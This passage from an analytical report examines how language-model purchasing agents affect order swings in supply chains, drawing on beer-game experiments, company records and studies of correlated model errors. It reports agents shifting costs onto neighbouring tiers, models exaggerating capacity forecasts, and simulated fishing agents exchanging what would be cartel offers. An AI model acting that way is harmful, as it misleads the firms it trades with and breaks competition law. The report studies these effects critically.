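The inference breaks down when an order is zero. If demand then fell from 8 cases to 5, the rule would call for a negative order, so the retailer would order nothing and the supplier could infer only that customers had bought 6 cases or fewer. The inference also requires the retailer to follow a fixed rule that the supplier knows. A language model follows no such rule and may order differently the next time it faces the same situation. Sales data should therefore be more useful to a supplier whose buyer is a language model than to one whose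 buyer uses a formula.

### What people do with the data

In the known-demand experiment described earlier, players saw only their own tier. Croson and Donohue repeated it on the same day with another 44 students, who also saw a bar chart of the stock or backlog at all four tiers, updated every week. Everyone already knew the range of customer demand, so the only new information in the chart was their partners' stock or backlog.

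| Average variance of orders | Own tier only | All stock visible | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10.7 | 10.1 | 6% |
| Wholesaler | 18.6 | 17.0 | 9% |
| Distributor | 47.8 | 23.2 | 52% |
| Factory | 58.0 | 36.4 | 37% |

Nearly all the benefit went to the two tiers furthest from the customer. Variance still rose at 23 of the 33 links between tiers, compared with 27 without the chart.

Even with the chart, 42 of the 44 players gave less weight to goods on order than to goods in stock, and the average weights hardly changed. Croson and Donohue had hoped the chart would correct this, since a retailer could now see that the wholesaler was out of stock and that its beer would be late. They think distributors and factories instead used the chart to anticipate their customers' orders. A distributor that sees the wholesaler's stock running down can prepare for a large order and is less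 likely to mistake it for a rise in consumer demand. If they are right, the useful information is the retailer's stock, shown to the factory, and a firm on a limited budget should start by tracking the stock closest to the customer.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Croson and Donohue report a p-value of 0.028 for the overall reduction and call the test two-tailed, but their test statistic of 1.92 would give a two-tailed p-value of about 0.055. The test also treats the 44 players as independent, although each player's orders depend on those of three teammates.

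The large replication's results, which Jiang and colleagues reproduce alongside their own, were mixed. At the University of Texas at Dallas, showing everyone's stock lowered the median variance of orders from 20.5 to 17.6, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.22). At the University of Wisconsin-Madison, the median fell from 30.9 to 19.8 (p = 0.048). The typical student did somewhat better with the data, but the mean variance at Wisconsin rose from 1,148 to 4,647 because a few students with the chart still panicked and placed enormous orders.

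Sales data can also fail to help. In *Supply Chain Decision Making*, Steckel, Gupta and Banerji (2004) gave players data on customer demand and found that the benefit depended on the pattern of demand. When demand kept changing, the data could distract players further up the chain.

### Language models given more data

Jiang and colleagues ran their steady game again with every agent able to see the stock and backlog at all four tiers. As before, only the retailer saw customer demand. Each arrow points from the chain without shared data to the chain with it.

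| Chain of four | Mean variance of orders | Median variance of orders | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.4 → 20.2 | 18.7 → 11.1 | $751 → $585 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.4 → 17.7 | 12.3 → 9.5 | $487 → $407 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.5 → 40.4 | 23.1 → 20.7 | $642 → $586 |
| GPT-5 | 31.4 → 13.7 | 13.9 → 11.9 | $567 → $412 |

With shared data, variance and cost fell in all four chains. The means fell by 31% to 56% but the medians by only 10% to 41%, so fewer extreme orders accounted for much of the gain. The DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 chains also cost about 15% less than the benchmark of roughly $480 for buyers that repeat every order, which no chain had beaten without shared data.

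Sharing information also removed a problem that the same researchers had found in mixed chains, where one strong model among weaker ones lowered its own tier's cost but raised the cost of the whole chain. They conclude that shared information aligns the agents' interests with those of the chain.

But the agents received new instructions along with the new data. Without sharing, they were told to decide from their own local information. With sharing, they were told to "use this shared information to make globally optimal decisions". An agent that then stops shifting costs onto its neighbours may be following that instruction rather than responding to the data. The experiment shows that the data and the instruction work in combination, but it can't separate their effects.

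Long and colleagues shared information through an orchestrator, a central agent that could see the whole chain and passed selected facts to the others without making any decisions. Telling every agent the current week's customer demand had these effects on the average cost over 20 weeks:

| Chain of four | Without demand data | With demand data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | $4,383 | −38% |
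| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $1,559 | −25% |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,765 | −18% |
| Small Qwen model | $728 | $678 | −7% |

The saving for GPT-4o mini is far too large to be due to chance. The $377 saving for GPT-5 mini is less certain because that chain's cost varied so much between runs. If its costs varied as much with the demand data as without it, the saving would be only about 1.6 standard errors, with 30 runs in each set.

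A budget that caps orders also provides some of the benefit of sharing demand data. Adding the data to the budget cut the cost of GPT-5 mini's chain by less than 1%, from $1,608 to $1,596, but it cut the cost of Llama 4 Maverick's chain by 14%.

Sharing more data sometimes made results worse. When Long and colleagues added five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility, GPT-4o mini's cost fell by 69% instead of 38%, but the more advanced models did worse than with the current week's demand alone. The researchers also report that data on inventory position and pipeline inventory helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse, but they give no figures and don't specify whether the agents saw their own pipeline or everyone's.

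### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the games. In Long and colleagues' version, the factory doesn't know that customers have doubled their orders, and it can learn this from a single demand figure. In the steady game of Jiang and colleagues, this week's demand doesn't help predict next week's. An upstream agent there needs to know why its customer has just placed a large order, and the customer's stock can explain that. Demand data could therefore be the right thing to share in the first game and stock data in the second.

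The studies also measured different outcomes. Jiang and colleagues report order variance and cost, while Long and colleagues report cost savings, which don't guarantee steadier orders.

Zhang and colleagues used the same random demand as Jiang and colleagues but got a different result, so the games don't explain everything. They reran Croson and Donohue's experiment with 11 models, using 11 teams in each condition and the full 48 weeks. In the sharing condition, every agent saw the inventory position of the whole team. Their summary table lists only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini as passing the test for a reduction in order variance, but LLaMA 3.3 70B should also pass, since their appendix gives it a p-value of 0.0042. The p-values for GPT-4 and Qwen 2.5 32B were 0.96 and 0.99. Because the test looked only for a decrease, these models' orders probably varied more with the shared data than without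 it. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which sharing also made no significant difference to GPT-4 (p = 0.573).

Differences in ability between models can't explain these conflicting results, because some of the models are the same or nearly the same. DeepSeek-V3 became much steadier in the study by Jiang and colleagues but failed the test used by Zhang and colleagues. Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 8B also failed that test, but *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that sharing information significantly reduced order variance with both.

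The difference in significance thresholds explains part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues required a p-value below 0.01. Of the four chains in Jiang and colleagues' main study, only DeepSeek-V3's would have met that threshold on the rank test. The others had p-values between 0.018 and 0.044. But a stricter threshold can't explain why Zhang and colleagues found a probable increase where Jiang and colleagues found a decrease.

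The instructions are a more likely cause. Zhang and colleagues gave every agent the goal of minimizing the team's cost and varied only whether it could see the team's inventory. For most models, seeing the inventory made no clear difference. This suggests that some of the improvement in the other study came from telling the agents to think about the whole chain.

The form of the data may matter as well. Zhang and colleagues shared the sum of stock on hand and goods on order. A wholesaler with 20 cases on the shelf then looks the same as one with an empty shelf and 20 cases on the way, although only the first can ship anything this week. Jiang and colleagues showed stock and backlog separately and left out the pipeline of goods on order. An effect of the data's form would also fit Long and colleagues' report that inventory position and pipeline data often did harm.

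It is also unclear where in the chain the benefit appears. Among the students in Croson and Donohue's study, the distributor and factory gained the most. In the simulations of Zhang and colleagues, upstream agents could destabilize the chain even when the agents nearer the customer responded sensibly to the shared data.

A single experiment could largely settle whether sharing information steadies orders. It would run one game with four levels of data (nothing extra, customer demand, other tiers' stock, and other tiers' stock plus pipeline), with and without the instruction to serve the whole chain, and with both steady demand and demand that jumps. With 32 runs of 20 weeks in each of the 16 conditions, the agents would place about 41,000 orders per model. Zhang and colleagues made more than four million calls to a model in one part of their study, so cost is no obstacle. The researchers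 would need to report order variance at each tier as well as total cost. If the instruction alone steadied orders, a firm could get that benefit without seeing other firms' records.

### Sharing with one neighbour

Getting two neighbouring firms to share information is easier than getting all four firms in a chain to share everything. In *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, Jiang and colleagues compared full sharing with sharing between only one pair: retailer and wholesaler, wholesaler and distributor, or distributor and factory. Each chain consisted of four copies of DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen 2.5 32B or Llama 3.1 8B.

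The paper reports that sharing information between just one pair of agents brought benefits comparable to those of full transparency. If that holds up, a retailer and its wholesaler could steady a whole chain without needing anyone else to agree. However, the paper doesn't give the order variances behind the comparison, so the difference could still be sizeable. It also doesn't identify the best pair to connect.

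The researchers then replaced the two data-sharing agents in a chain of Llama agents with DeepSeek or Qwen agents. Order variance in these mixed chains closely matched that of an all-Qwen chain. Earlier, placing a single strong model upstream among weaker ones had made matters worse, so two strong models that share stock data may be a safer upgrade than one working alone. Testing the two strong agents without shared data would separate the effect of the better models from that of the sharing.

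### Sharing plans as well as data

Agents built on language models can share their plans as well as current stock and sales figures, and some researchers hope that this will let them coordinate without a central planner. Jannelli, Schoepf and colleagues (2026) take the most direct approach in *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* and have the agents seek a consensus.

Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Ripple Effect Protocol*, propose a more structured exchange. Each week an agent sends its neighbours its order along with a "sensitivity", a statement of how the order would change if conditions changed. A retailer ordering 120 units might add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%, and 5 fewer if its supplier's capacity improved. The protocol can combine the statements from an agent's neighbours with a numerical formula or with a language model that reads them as text. It then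 uses the result to adjust a few numbers that guide the agent's next order, such as its target inventory.

The wholesaler can't tell from a plain order for 120 units whether the retailer expects the surge to last, but it can tell from the sensitivity, at least if the retailer knows.

Chopra and colleagues tested this in a 20-week beer game in which demand doubled in week 4. The chain's costs were $7,300 when agents exchanged orders and free-form explanations, and $4,251, or 42% less, when they used the protocol. With the protocol, orders settled within 3 or 4 weeks of the doubling, compared with more than 10 weeks without it. Costs were $4,680 with the numerical version, so most of the saving didn't depend on the agents' use of language.

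These figures come from only three to five runs of each set-up, and the cost of a language-model chain can vary a lot between runs, so the true saving could be much smaller or larger. All the agents ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, and a stronger model might need less help. The tests included no chain in which agents exchanged only orders, so it is unclear whether the free-form explanations in the $7,300 chain helped or added confusion.

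Besides sharing information, the protocol adjusts each agent's inventory target, which brings it closer to a joint ordering policy. A useful comparison would give the same model a sensible fixed target and no messages, since that might achieve much of the saving.

### Why firms hold back or distort data

Real firms have reasons to withhold information and to mislead, but in nearly all these experiments the simulator supplied the shared figures, so they were always true and nobody could withhold them. Chopra and colleagues let agents write their own messages but assumed the agents were cooperative, and left false reports to future work.

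A firm may not share its sales data if it gains little from doing so. In Croson and Donohue's experiment, sharing the data reduced the variance of the retailer's orders by 6% and the distributor's by 52%. They note that a firm may not keep its savings, since a powerful customer could demand a share or competition could force it to lower its prices. A large retailer may be able to demand payment for its sales data, while a small one may have to give it away.

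Sharing information can also weaken a firm's bargaining position, since a supplier that can see its customer's backlog can charge more for fast delivery. A sensitivity statement reveals even more, because it describes how the retailer would respond to conditions that haven't happened yet.

Suppliers have their own reason to be cautious about sharing stock data, because buyers who compete for the same goods may start ration gaming when they see stock running low. The beer game doesn't include this risk because each supplier has only one customer. Sharing data that steadies a single chain could therefore set off a rush of orders among rival buyers, and none of these experiments would have detected it.

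Forecasts are especially easy to distort. Suppose a manufacturer expects to need 100 units but tells its supplier to build capacity for 130. The extra capacity protects the manufacturer from losing sales if demand is higher than expected, and the supplier pays for the idle 30 if it isn't. The manufacturer therefore does better by exaggerating, unless it has to commit to buying. In standard theory, the supplier realizes this and ignores the forecast.

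Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Özer, Zheng and Chen (2011) in which people playing manufacturers sent suppliers, also played by people, forecasts they could falsify without penalty. Manufacturers with better prospects sent higher forecasts, and suppliers built more capacity in response to higher forecasts. When Zhang and colleagues gave both roles to language models, 10 of the 11 models reproduced both patterns. The exception was the smallest LLaMA model, which ignored the forecast when it played the supplier.

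This shows that the models' messages carried information, but not that they were honest. A manufacturer that adds 30 units to every forecast will still send higher forecasts when its prospects are better. A supplier could learn to subtract the 30 units, but only if the exaggeration stayed the same from one order to the next, which it may not because today's language models are inconsistent buyers.

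The safest data to share is therefore data that a firm would have trouble faking, such as a direct feed from its tills. Such data covers past sales but not the plans that a protocol like that of Chopra and colleagues is meant to exchange.

Competition law limits what firms can share, even when they want to be honest. The United States and the European Union prohibit competitors from agreeing to restrict output or fix prices, and exchanging plans about either can alone break the law. A shop that shares sales figures with its supplier runs much less risk, since the two don't compete. The risk grows when the supplier also serves the shop's rivals, or when one software company runs the buying agents for the shop and its rivals, because one firm's plans can then reach another through that supplier or software company.

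An agent may not notice when it crosses this line. Chopra and colleagues also tested their protocol on 12 simulated fishing companies that shared the same waters. The agents told one another that they could keep their fleets small if the others did the same, a message that would be an offer to form a cartel if rival manufacturers sent it. Overfishing still depleted the stock, but later than it did without the protocol, and the companies avoided losses.

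## Records from real firms and deployed systems

The evidence so far comes from formulas, games and simulators. Company records are harder to interpret because nobody can rerun a firm with a different buyer, but they show that order swings often grow in real supply chains too. How much they grow depends heavily on whether researchers look at whole industries, single companies or single products.

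### Industries, companies and products

*In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) compared the variance of the goods flowing into U.S. industries with the variance of those industries' sales. Wholesale industries amplified swings, but retail industries generally did not, and neither did most manufacturing industries. Manufacturers' demand was not much more volatile than retailers', which would be unlikely if swings grew at every tier.

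This result depends largely on whether the data include seasonal swings. Of the 75 industries, 39 showed amplification in the raw data, and 61 did after the researchers removed seasonal patterns. Toy makers, for example, expect high sales in December and can build up stock from the summer, so their production varies less than their sales. This smoothing of predictable swings can outweigh the amplification of unexpected ones. The beer game has no seasons, so its laboratory results are better compared with the figure of 61.

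Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, repeated the exercise for individual companies, using the quarterly accounts of more than 4,000 listed U.S. firms from 1974 to 2008. Companies don't publish their orders, so the researchers estimated them by taking the cost of goods sold as demand and adding the change in inventory. For example, if a firm sold goods costing $50 million while its inventory rose from $20 million to $25 million, its estimated orders would be $55 million.

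By this measure, 65% of the firms amplified swings. On average, the variance of orders was 15.8% higher than the variance of demand (a ratio of about 1.16), and the median difference was 6.7%. Among Croson and Donohue's students, the variance ratio averaged about 1.75 per link.

| Sector | Order variance minus demand variance, as a share of demand variance | Part due to predictable seasons |
|---|---|---|
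| Retail | −3.2% | −12.5% |
| Wholesale | 17.8% | −3.6% |
| Manufacturing | 19.6% | −3.9% |
| Mining, oil and gas | 10.0% | −1.8% |
| All firms | 15.8% | −5.0% |

Negative figures mean smoothing. (The retail total is too close to zero to distinguish from no effect.)

The two studies can both be right, because random swings largely cancel when firms are added together, but seasonal swings don't. Suppose ten firms each have seasonal demand with a variance of 1 and independent random demand with a variance of 1. In its orders, each firm reduces the seasonal variance to 0.8 and raises the random variance to 1.3, so the total variance of its orders is 1.05 times that of its demand. Because the firms share the same seasons, the industry's seasonal variance is 100 in demand and 80 in orders. The random variance is only 10 in demand and 13 in orders. The industry's ratio is therefore 93 ÷ 110, or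 0.85, even though each firm's orders vary more than its demand.

When Bray and Mendelson combined firms into broader and broader industries, more of the swings cancelled out, and the average excess fell from 15.8% to 5.5%, then to 1.2% and finally to −1.7%. This cancelling helps a supplier with many customers, as long as those customers don't all change their orders at once. Buyers that use the same model and react to the same news might all change their orders together.

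Quarterly accounts also hide swings. If a shop orders 8 cases one week and none the next, its orders still total 48 cases over any 12 weeks. *Masking the bullwhip effect in retail* found in a manufacturer's weekly records that combining products, locations or periods conceals amplification. Accounts also record only goods that moved, so they may not show the most damaging kind of order inflation, in which customers later cancel their orders.

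Linking firms to their customers gives a higher figure. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data* matched U.S. suppliers with their major customers and found an average amplification of 1.90 across 14,933 pairs. Some of the difference could come from firm size, since a supplier's major customers are often large firms with steadier sales.

Bray and Mendelson also separated swings by how much warning firms had. Changes in demand that a firm learned of less than a quarter ahead caused 51% of the amplification, and changes it knew about more than three quarters ahead caused 30%, so panicked reactions to surprises explain only part of it. Average amplification was a third lower after 1995, when ordering software and shared data spread widely, than before. The timing fits the view that better information makes supply chains more stable, though the accounts can't show what caused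 the fall.

### Cisco's disappearing orders

In the spring of 2001, the network equipment maker Cisco took one of the largest inventory losses on record. eWeek reported an excess inventory charge of $2.2 billion and a quarterly net loss of $2.69 billion. The Los Angeles Times (2001) put the write-off at $2.5 billion and reported 8,500 layoffs and a 30% fall in sales. That fall must be from the previous quarter, since sales were only about 4% lower than a year earlier.

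Nobody disputes Cisco's loss, but explanations for it differ. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, blamed the economy. Erica Plambeck of Stanford University thought the downturn was only part of the cause. According to MHL News, she argued that Cisco had failed to notice duplicate orders in its backlog and would have lost much less if it had noticed them. The CFO (2001) attributed the loss to stock that Cisco had built up to shorten its lead times, which left it holding components for orders that never came.

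Duplicate orders can lead a supplier to overestimate both demand and the sales it loses to slow delivery. Suppose 100 customers are tired of waiting, and each places the same order with three distributors, planning to keep whichever delivery comes first. The manufacturer sees 300 orders, 100 sales and 200 cancellations. If it doesn't know about the duplicates, it may conclude that 300 customers wanted its product and 200 gave up because delivery was slow. Building up stock to deliver faster then looks like an excellent investment. The second and third explanations may therefore describe the same mistake.

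None of these accounts gives the number of duplicate orders, so the share of the write-off they caused is unknown. The case does show what an inflated order can cost a supplier that acts on it. The trading tournaments could not show this because their suppliers were fixed.

### The memory-chip shortage of 2026

Memory makers have worried about hoarding since demand from AI data centres began to outrun supply in 2025. In January 2026, TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026) relayed a Nikkei Asia report that the three largest makers had started to question customers' orders, asking who the final customers were and how much they were buying. One buyer quoted in EMSNow's *Big three memory chip manufacturers policing customers to prevent hoarding* said the makers had asked whether its customers' demand was real.

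That is evidence only that suppliers suspected double ordering. The coverage in trade publications draws on the same Nikkei Asia report, so it counts as one source, and it gives no figure for duplicate or inflated orders. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron work to block memory hoarding* assumes that customers have overbought because they have every reason to, which is sensible, but it doesn't measure how much they overbought. In another Nikkei Asia story, published by KrASIA as *Rampant AI demand throws the memory chip market into turmoil*, a component supplier qualified the demand figures with "if the numbers are real".

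The share of orders that suppliers fill can't settle the question either. According to PC Gamer, Samsung said it could fill only 70% of orders for DRAM, the main working memory in computers and phones. At that rate, customers who ordered 100 units would receive 70. They would be 30 units short if they needed all 100, 10 short if they needed 80 and had padded their orders, and not short at all if they needed 70. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK hynix warn AI-driven memory shortages could last until 2027* reported that by April 2026 Samsung's rate had fallen to a record low as customers rushed to secure future supply. Such a rush lowers the rate whether or not the buyers ever use the chips.

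Prices suggest that much of the demand is genuine. Vellante (2026) notes in *Micron's memory boom* that Micron's DRAM prices rose by more than 60% in one quarter while the quantity it shipped barely grew. Micron has also introduced take-or-pay contracts, which require customers to pay for the agreed amount even if they don't take delivery. Few firms would sign one for an order they meant to cancel, though a firm that wanted a stockpile might.

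Inflated orders usually come to light when a shortage ends and customers stop buying. Tom's Hardware describes this happening after the pandemic, when customers had overbooked and built up their own stocks. By the end of 2022, memory sales had dropped by almost a third. The present shortage hasn't reached that stage. The chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst of it to last until mid-2027 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns that overcapacity may follow.

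AI is involved in this shortage because data centres need the chips. None of these reports attributes the rush to purchasing software.

### Formulas that people can override

Most automated ordering still uses formulas, and records from a Chinese supermarket chain show in unusual detail how they work day to day. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses the chain's records for 73 large stores supplied by a single warehouse in Shanghai, covering 1,370 days from 2011 to 2014.

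Each morning, the chain's software recommends an order for every product in every store. It uses ten inputs, including average sales over the last 35 days, the season and the size of a standard batch. A few hours later, an employee opens a spreadsheet with the recommendations filled in, changes about one in ten, and sends the orders. The spreadsheet also shows how much stock the warehouse has left, which the software doesn't use in its recommendations.

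Orders varied far more at this level of detail than in company accounts. The typical standard deviation of a product's shipments was 4.6 times that of its sales, a variance ratio of about 21. Most of the extra variation came from batching. A store might sell one or two packs of a strawberry milkshake a day but receive them 9 or 45 at a time.

The stores also stockpiled. On a given day, a store had a 9.6% chance of ordering a product when the warehouse was reasonably well stocked, and a 12.8% chance when warehouse stock was in its lowest tenth. This increase appeared in 60 of the 61 stores with enough data. The stores had reason to fear shortages, because the warehouse filled 95% of orders in normal times and only 36% when its stock was that low. Low warehouse stock raised the chance of an order by 5 to 7 percentage points for the products that ran short most often, but by no more than about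 1.4 points for those that ran short least often.

Two store managers told Bray and colleagues that their staff did this on purpose, and that it would be negligent not to watch the warehouse's stock. The staff's bonuses depended partly on avoiding stockouts. The researchers modeled the stores' decisions and estimated that these runs on the warehouse raised their measures of the bullwhip effect by 6% to 19%. They call their findings the first hard evidence of ration gaming in a real supply chain.

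This case differs from the tournament version, in which buyers asked for more than they wanted. The stores wanted the extra stock and were trying to get it before other stores did. The warehouse filled orders in the sequence it received them, so an exaggerated order would only have brought a store goods it didn't want.

A formula that doesn't use the warehouse's stock as an input can't respond to it directly, so the runs probably came from the changes that people made. Automating the last step with the same formula might have prevented them. A language model given the whole spreadsheet and told to avoid stockouts would have both the information and a reason to start a run itself. The case is also a field example of the danger of showing scarce stock to rival buyers, which the experiments on information sharing left out.

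Removing people doesn't help if the recommendations are bad. In early 2001 Nike announced that new planning software from i2 Technologies had led it to order too many of some shoes and too few of others, costing it about $100 million in sales in one quarter. i2 replied that Nike had customized the software heavily and had not followed i2's advice on how to introduce it. Outsiders can't tell how much of the loss came from the forecasting method, the data Nike supplied, or planners who were new to the system. All of these explanations concern one firm's planning, so the case is evidence about a faulty automated plan, not about interacting buyers.

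### Trained policies at Amazon and Alibaba

Large online retailers have let programs trained on past sales choose order quantities. In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), most of them at Amazon, built a simulator from the company's historical records and trained an ordering policy in it. The policy decides how much of each product to buy, but the product range and suppliers are fixed in advance. In a trial that randomly assigned real products to the new policy or the existing method, the new policy reduced inventory by about 12% with no significant change in revenue.

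A randomized trial is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, even when the company runs it on its own products. But the researchers judged the policy by Amazon's inventory and revenue. A policy could improve both while sending suppliers less regular orders, as several agents did in the tournaments, and a trial designed this way would not detect the change in orders.

Alibaba's software used to recommend orders that human buyers could ignore. In *AI vs. Human Buyers*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe a newer system, based on reinforcement learning, whose orders are final. They report that it had fewer stockouts and less inventory than the human buyers. During China's pandemic lockdowns, the human buyers ordered in a panic, which produced a bullwhip effect, while the system detected the change in suppliers' behavior and reacted less.

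This is the best field evidence that automation can steady orders, and like the supermarket study, it suggests that human overrides are a source of trouble. However, the result was reported by people who worked on the system, and it comes from one retailer whose suppliers mostly used other methods. If many retailers had run similar systems, they would have faced the same difficulty as agents trained at the same time in the beer game.

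### Language models that buy

Language-model agents have a much shorter record in real purchasing. Many of the products that software companies announced in 2025 handle tasks around an order but don't set its quantity. Microsoft's Supplier Communications Agent, for example, asks suppliers to confirm purchase orders and follows up on late ones, after a person or the buyer's planning system has decided how much to buy. An error by such an agent could delay a delivery, but it can't cause the kind of over-ordering seen in the beer game.

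In one small trial in 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, let a version of Anthropic's model Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude decided what to stock, when to reorder and what to charge, while Andon's staff filled the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. The shop lost money. When employees jokingly asked for cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal, Claude bought a batch and sold them at a loss.

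Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models with better tools had mostly stopped the losses. The companies that ran the trial also measured its results, although they reported the failures openly. The trial had one buyer, no rivals and a cooperative wholesaler, so it tested an agent's judgement in a single shop and couldn't show how several such agents would affect one another.

Sellers of purchasing software often advertise savings, but these are unproven without a comparison like Amazon's, against similar products bought the old way over the same weeks. A firm that installs an agent just as prices fall will appear to save money whatever the agent does. Even a sound comparison inside the buying firm would leave out costs that the agent shifted to other firms, as the stronger models did in the mixed chains.

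### No recorded shortage or glut from interacting AI buyers

Nobody appears to have documented a real shortage or glut caused by AI buyers reacting to one another. This is mildly reassuring about formulas and trained policies, which large retailers have used at scale for years. It is weak evidence about language models, because few of them have set order quantities, and only for a short time.

Quarterly company accounts would be slow to reveal a problem. Bray and Mendelson used only firms with at least 25 consecutive quarters of accounts, and a company that handed its ordering to language models at the start of 2025 will not have 25 quarters of data since the switch until 2031. Amplification also varies widely between firms, with an average of 15.8% and a standard deviation of roughly 45 percentage points. If language-model buyers raised a firm's amplification by 5 percentage points, a simple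 comparison would need about 1,300 firms that used them and 1,300 that did not to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing each firm with its own past would require fewer firms but still take years.

Few people could notice sooner. A component maker sees its customers' orders jump, but a purchase order doesn't normally record whether a person, a formula or a language model chose the quantity. The retailer knows which software it uses but can't see what happens at the factory. Someone would have to combine records from several tiers, but the firms that hold them have commercial reasons not to share them, especially after an embarrassing mistake.

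Even complete records might not be enough to establish what caused an order swing. If purchasing agents had inflated orders for memory chips in 2026, the effect would have coincided with a surge in demand from data centres, steep price rises and stockpiling by human buyers, each of which can produce the same pattern of orders. To separate these causes, an investigator would need to know what each agent saw when it placed an order and what it would have ordered in other circumstances, but ordinary purchasing records contain only the quantity.

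## What the evidence implies for deploying many buying agents at once

Firms have to rely mainly on simulations until company records can show how purchasing agents affect one another. Most of these simulations give each supplier only one customer, but a real supplier may have hundreds, many of them rivals willing to take deliveries meant for one another.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together, from conflict, in which agents' goals clash. The beer game mostly tests miscoordination, while ration gaming is an example of conflict. Much of the instability they describe comes from feedback loops, in which each agent's actions change the conditions the others respond to.

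The table lists five risks. "Demonstrated" means researchers have observed the effect in software agents, "modelled" means it follows from a calculation with assumed behaviour, and "conjectured" means it is plausible but untested.

| Risk | Status |
|---|---|
| Agents pass random variation upstream | Demonstrated in simulated chains |
| Agents inflate orders when goods are scarce | Demonstrated for software that people programmed to do so; conjectured for agents that choose their own strategy |
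| Buyers on similar models make the same errors | Demonstrated on other tasks; modelled for orders |
| Agents reorder much faster than goods can arrive | Modelled |
| A stockout spreads through a shared supplier | Conjectured |

### Noise and scarcity

The evidence is strongest for the first risk. In Long and colleagues' study, the agents' orders varied from run to run even when customer demand was the same every week, and the variation grew upstream. But a chain with one buyer per tier overstates the problem for a supplier with many customers. Suppose 100 customers each order 50 units on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If their orders vary independently, the total averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so the variation falls from 10% of the average to 1%.

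The effect of scarcity is harder to judge, because the tournament agents that inflated their orders were following strategies written by people. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "competitive resource overreach" for demands that make sense individually but together exceed a shared limit. In its test, five agents request computing power from one server. This resembles ration gaming, except that computing time can't be stockpiled.

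In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with limited capacity, each using a small language model to predict demand. In the most elaborate group, the agents ran on different models, learned from results and formed factions. When the resource could serve only one agent at a time, this group overloaded it 91.5% of the time, while agents in the favoured faction won 84.2% of their rounds.

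Johnson concludes that learning and model diversity both increase overload when capacity is scarce, but the evidence on diversity is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The simplest group performed best, but its agents made requests at random at a rate set to match the capacity, an advantage the other groups lacked. That rate would cause an overload about 26% of the time. Among the groups that learned, the one with identical models did worst. The agents also chose only whether to make a request, not how much to ask for, so the results provide little evidence about order sizes.

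### When buyers make the same mistake

Suppose 100 buyers each order 10 units too many on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The total excess averages 1,000 units whether or not their errors are related, and a supplier can learn to expect that. The spread around 1,000 depends on the correlation between the buyers' errors, written ρ:

standard deviation of the total = 5 × √(100 + 100 × 99 × ρ)

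| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the total excess |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 50 |
| 0.2 | 228 |
| 0.5 | 355 |
| 0.77 | 439 |
| 1 (identical) | 500 |

If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the excess will be between 900 and 1,100 units about 95% of the time. If they are identical, that range widens to 0 to 2,000 units. Even a modest correlation removes most of the protection a supplier gets from having many customers.

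Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split the variance of the average error into two parts:

(1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

Here σ² is the variance of one agent's error and N is the number of agents. The first part shrinks as N grows, but the second stays the same.

Studies of other tasks suggest that different models often make similar errors:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random.
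- Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.
- Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. After removing each model's response to the gap between price and true value, they estimated that the shared part made up about half of a single model's remaining variance.

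These figures probably exaggerate how alike the models are. Spiro measures each error against an outcome of 0 or 1 that is the same for every model, so two forecasters who always said "about 50%" would have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common. In the trading test, two models that responded sensibly to the same analyst's opinion would also count as correlated. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that how similar models appear depends on the baseline, including whether it accounts for some questions being harder than others.

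Using models from different AI companies may not do much to stop buying agents from making similar errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Ross and colleagues also found that correlation rose with capability. They found no significant effect of sharing a provider, though seven models are too few to rule one out.

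None of these studies measured order quantities. Researchers could test these directly and inexpensively by showing many models the same few hundred inventory positions and comparing their orders, both with identical instructions and with the varied ones that real firms would write. Firms using copies of the same model would also have different stock and customers, so a correlation of 1 between their orders is an upper limit.

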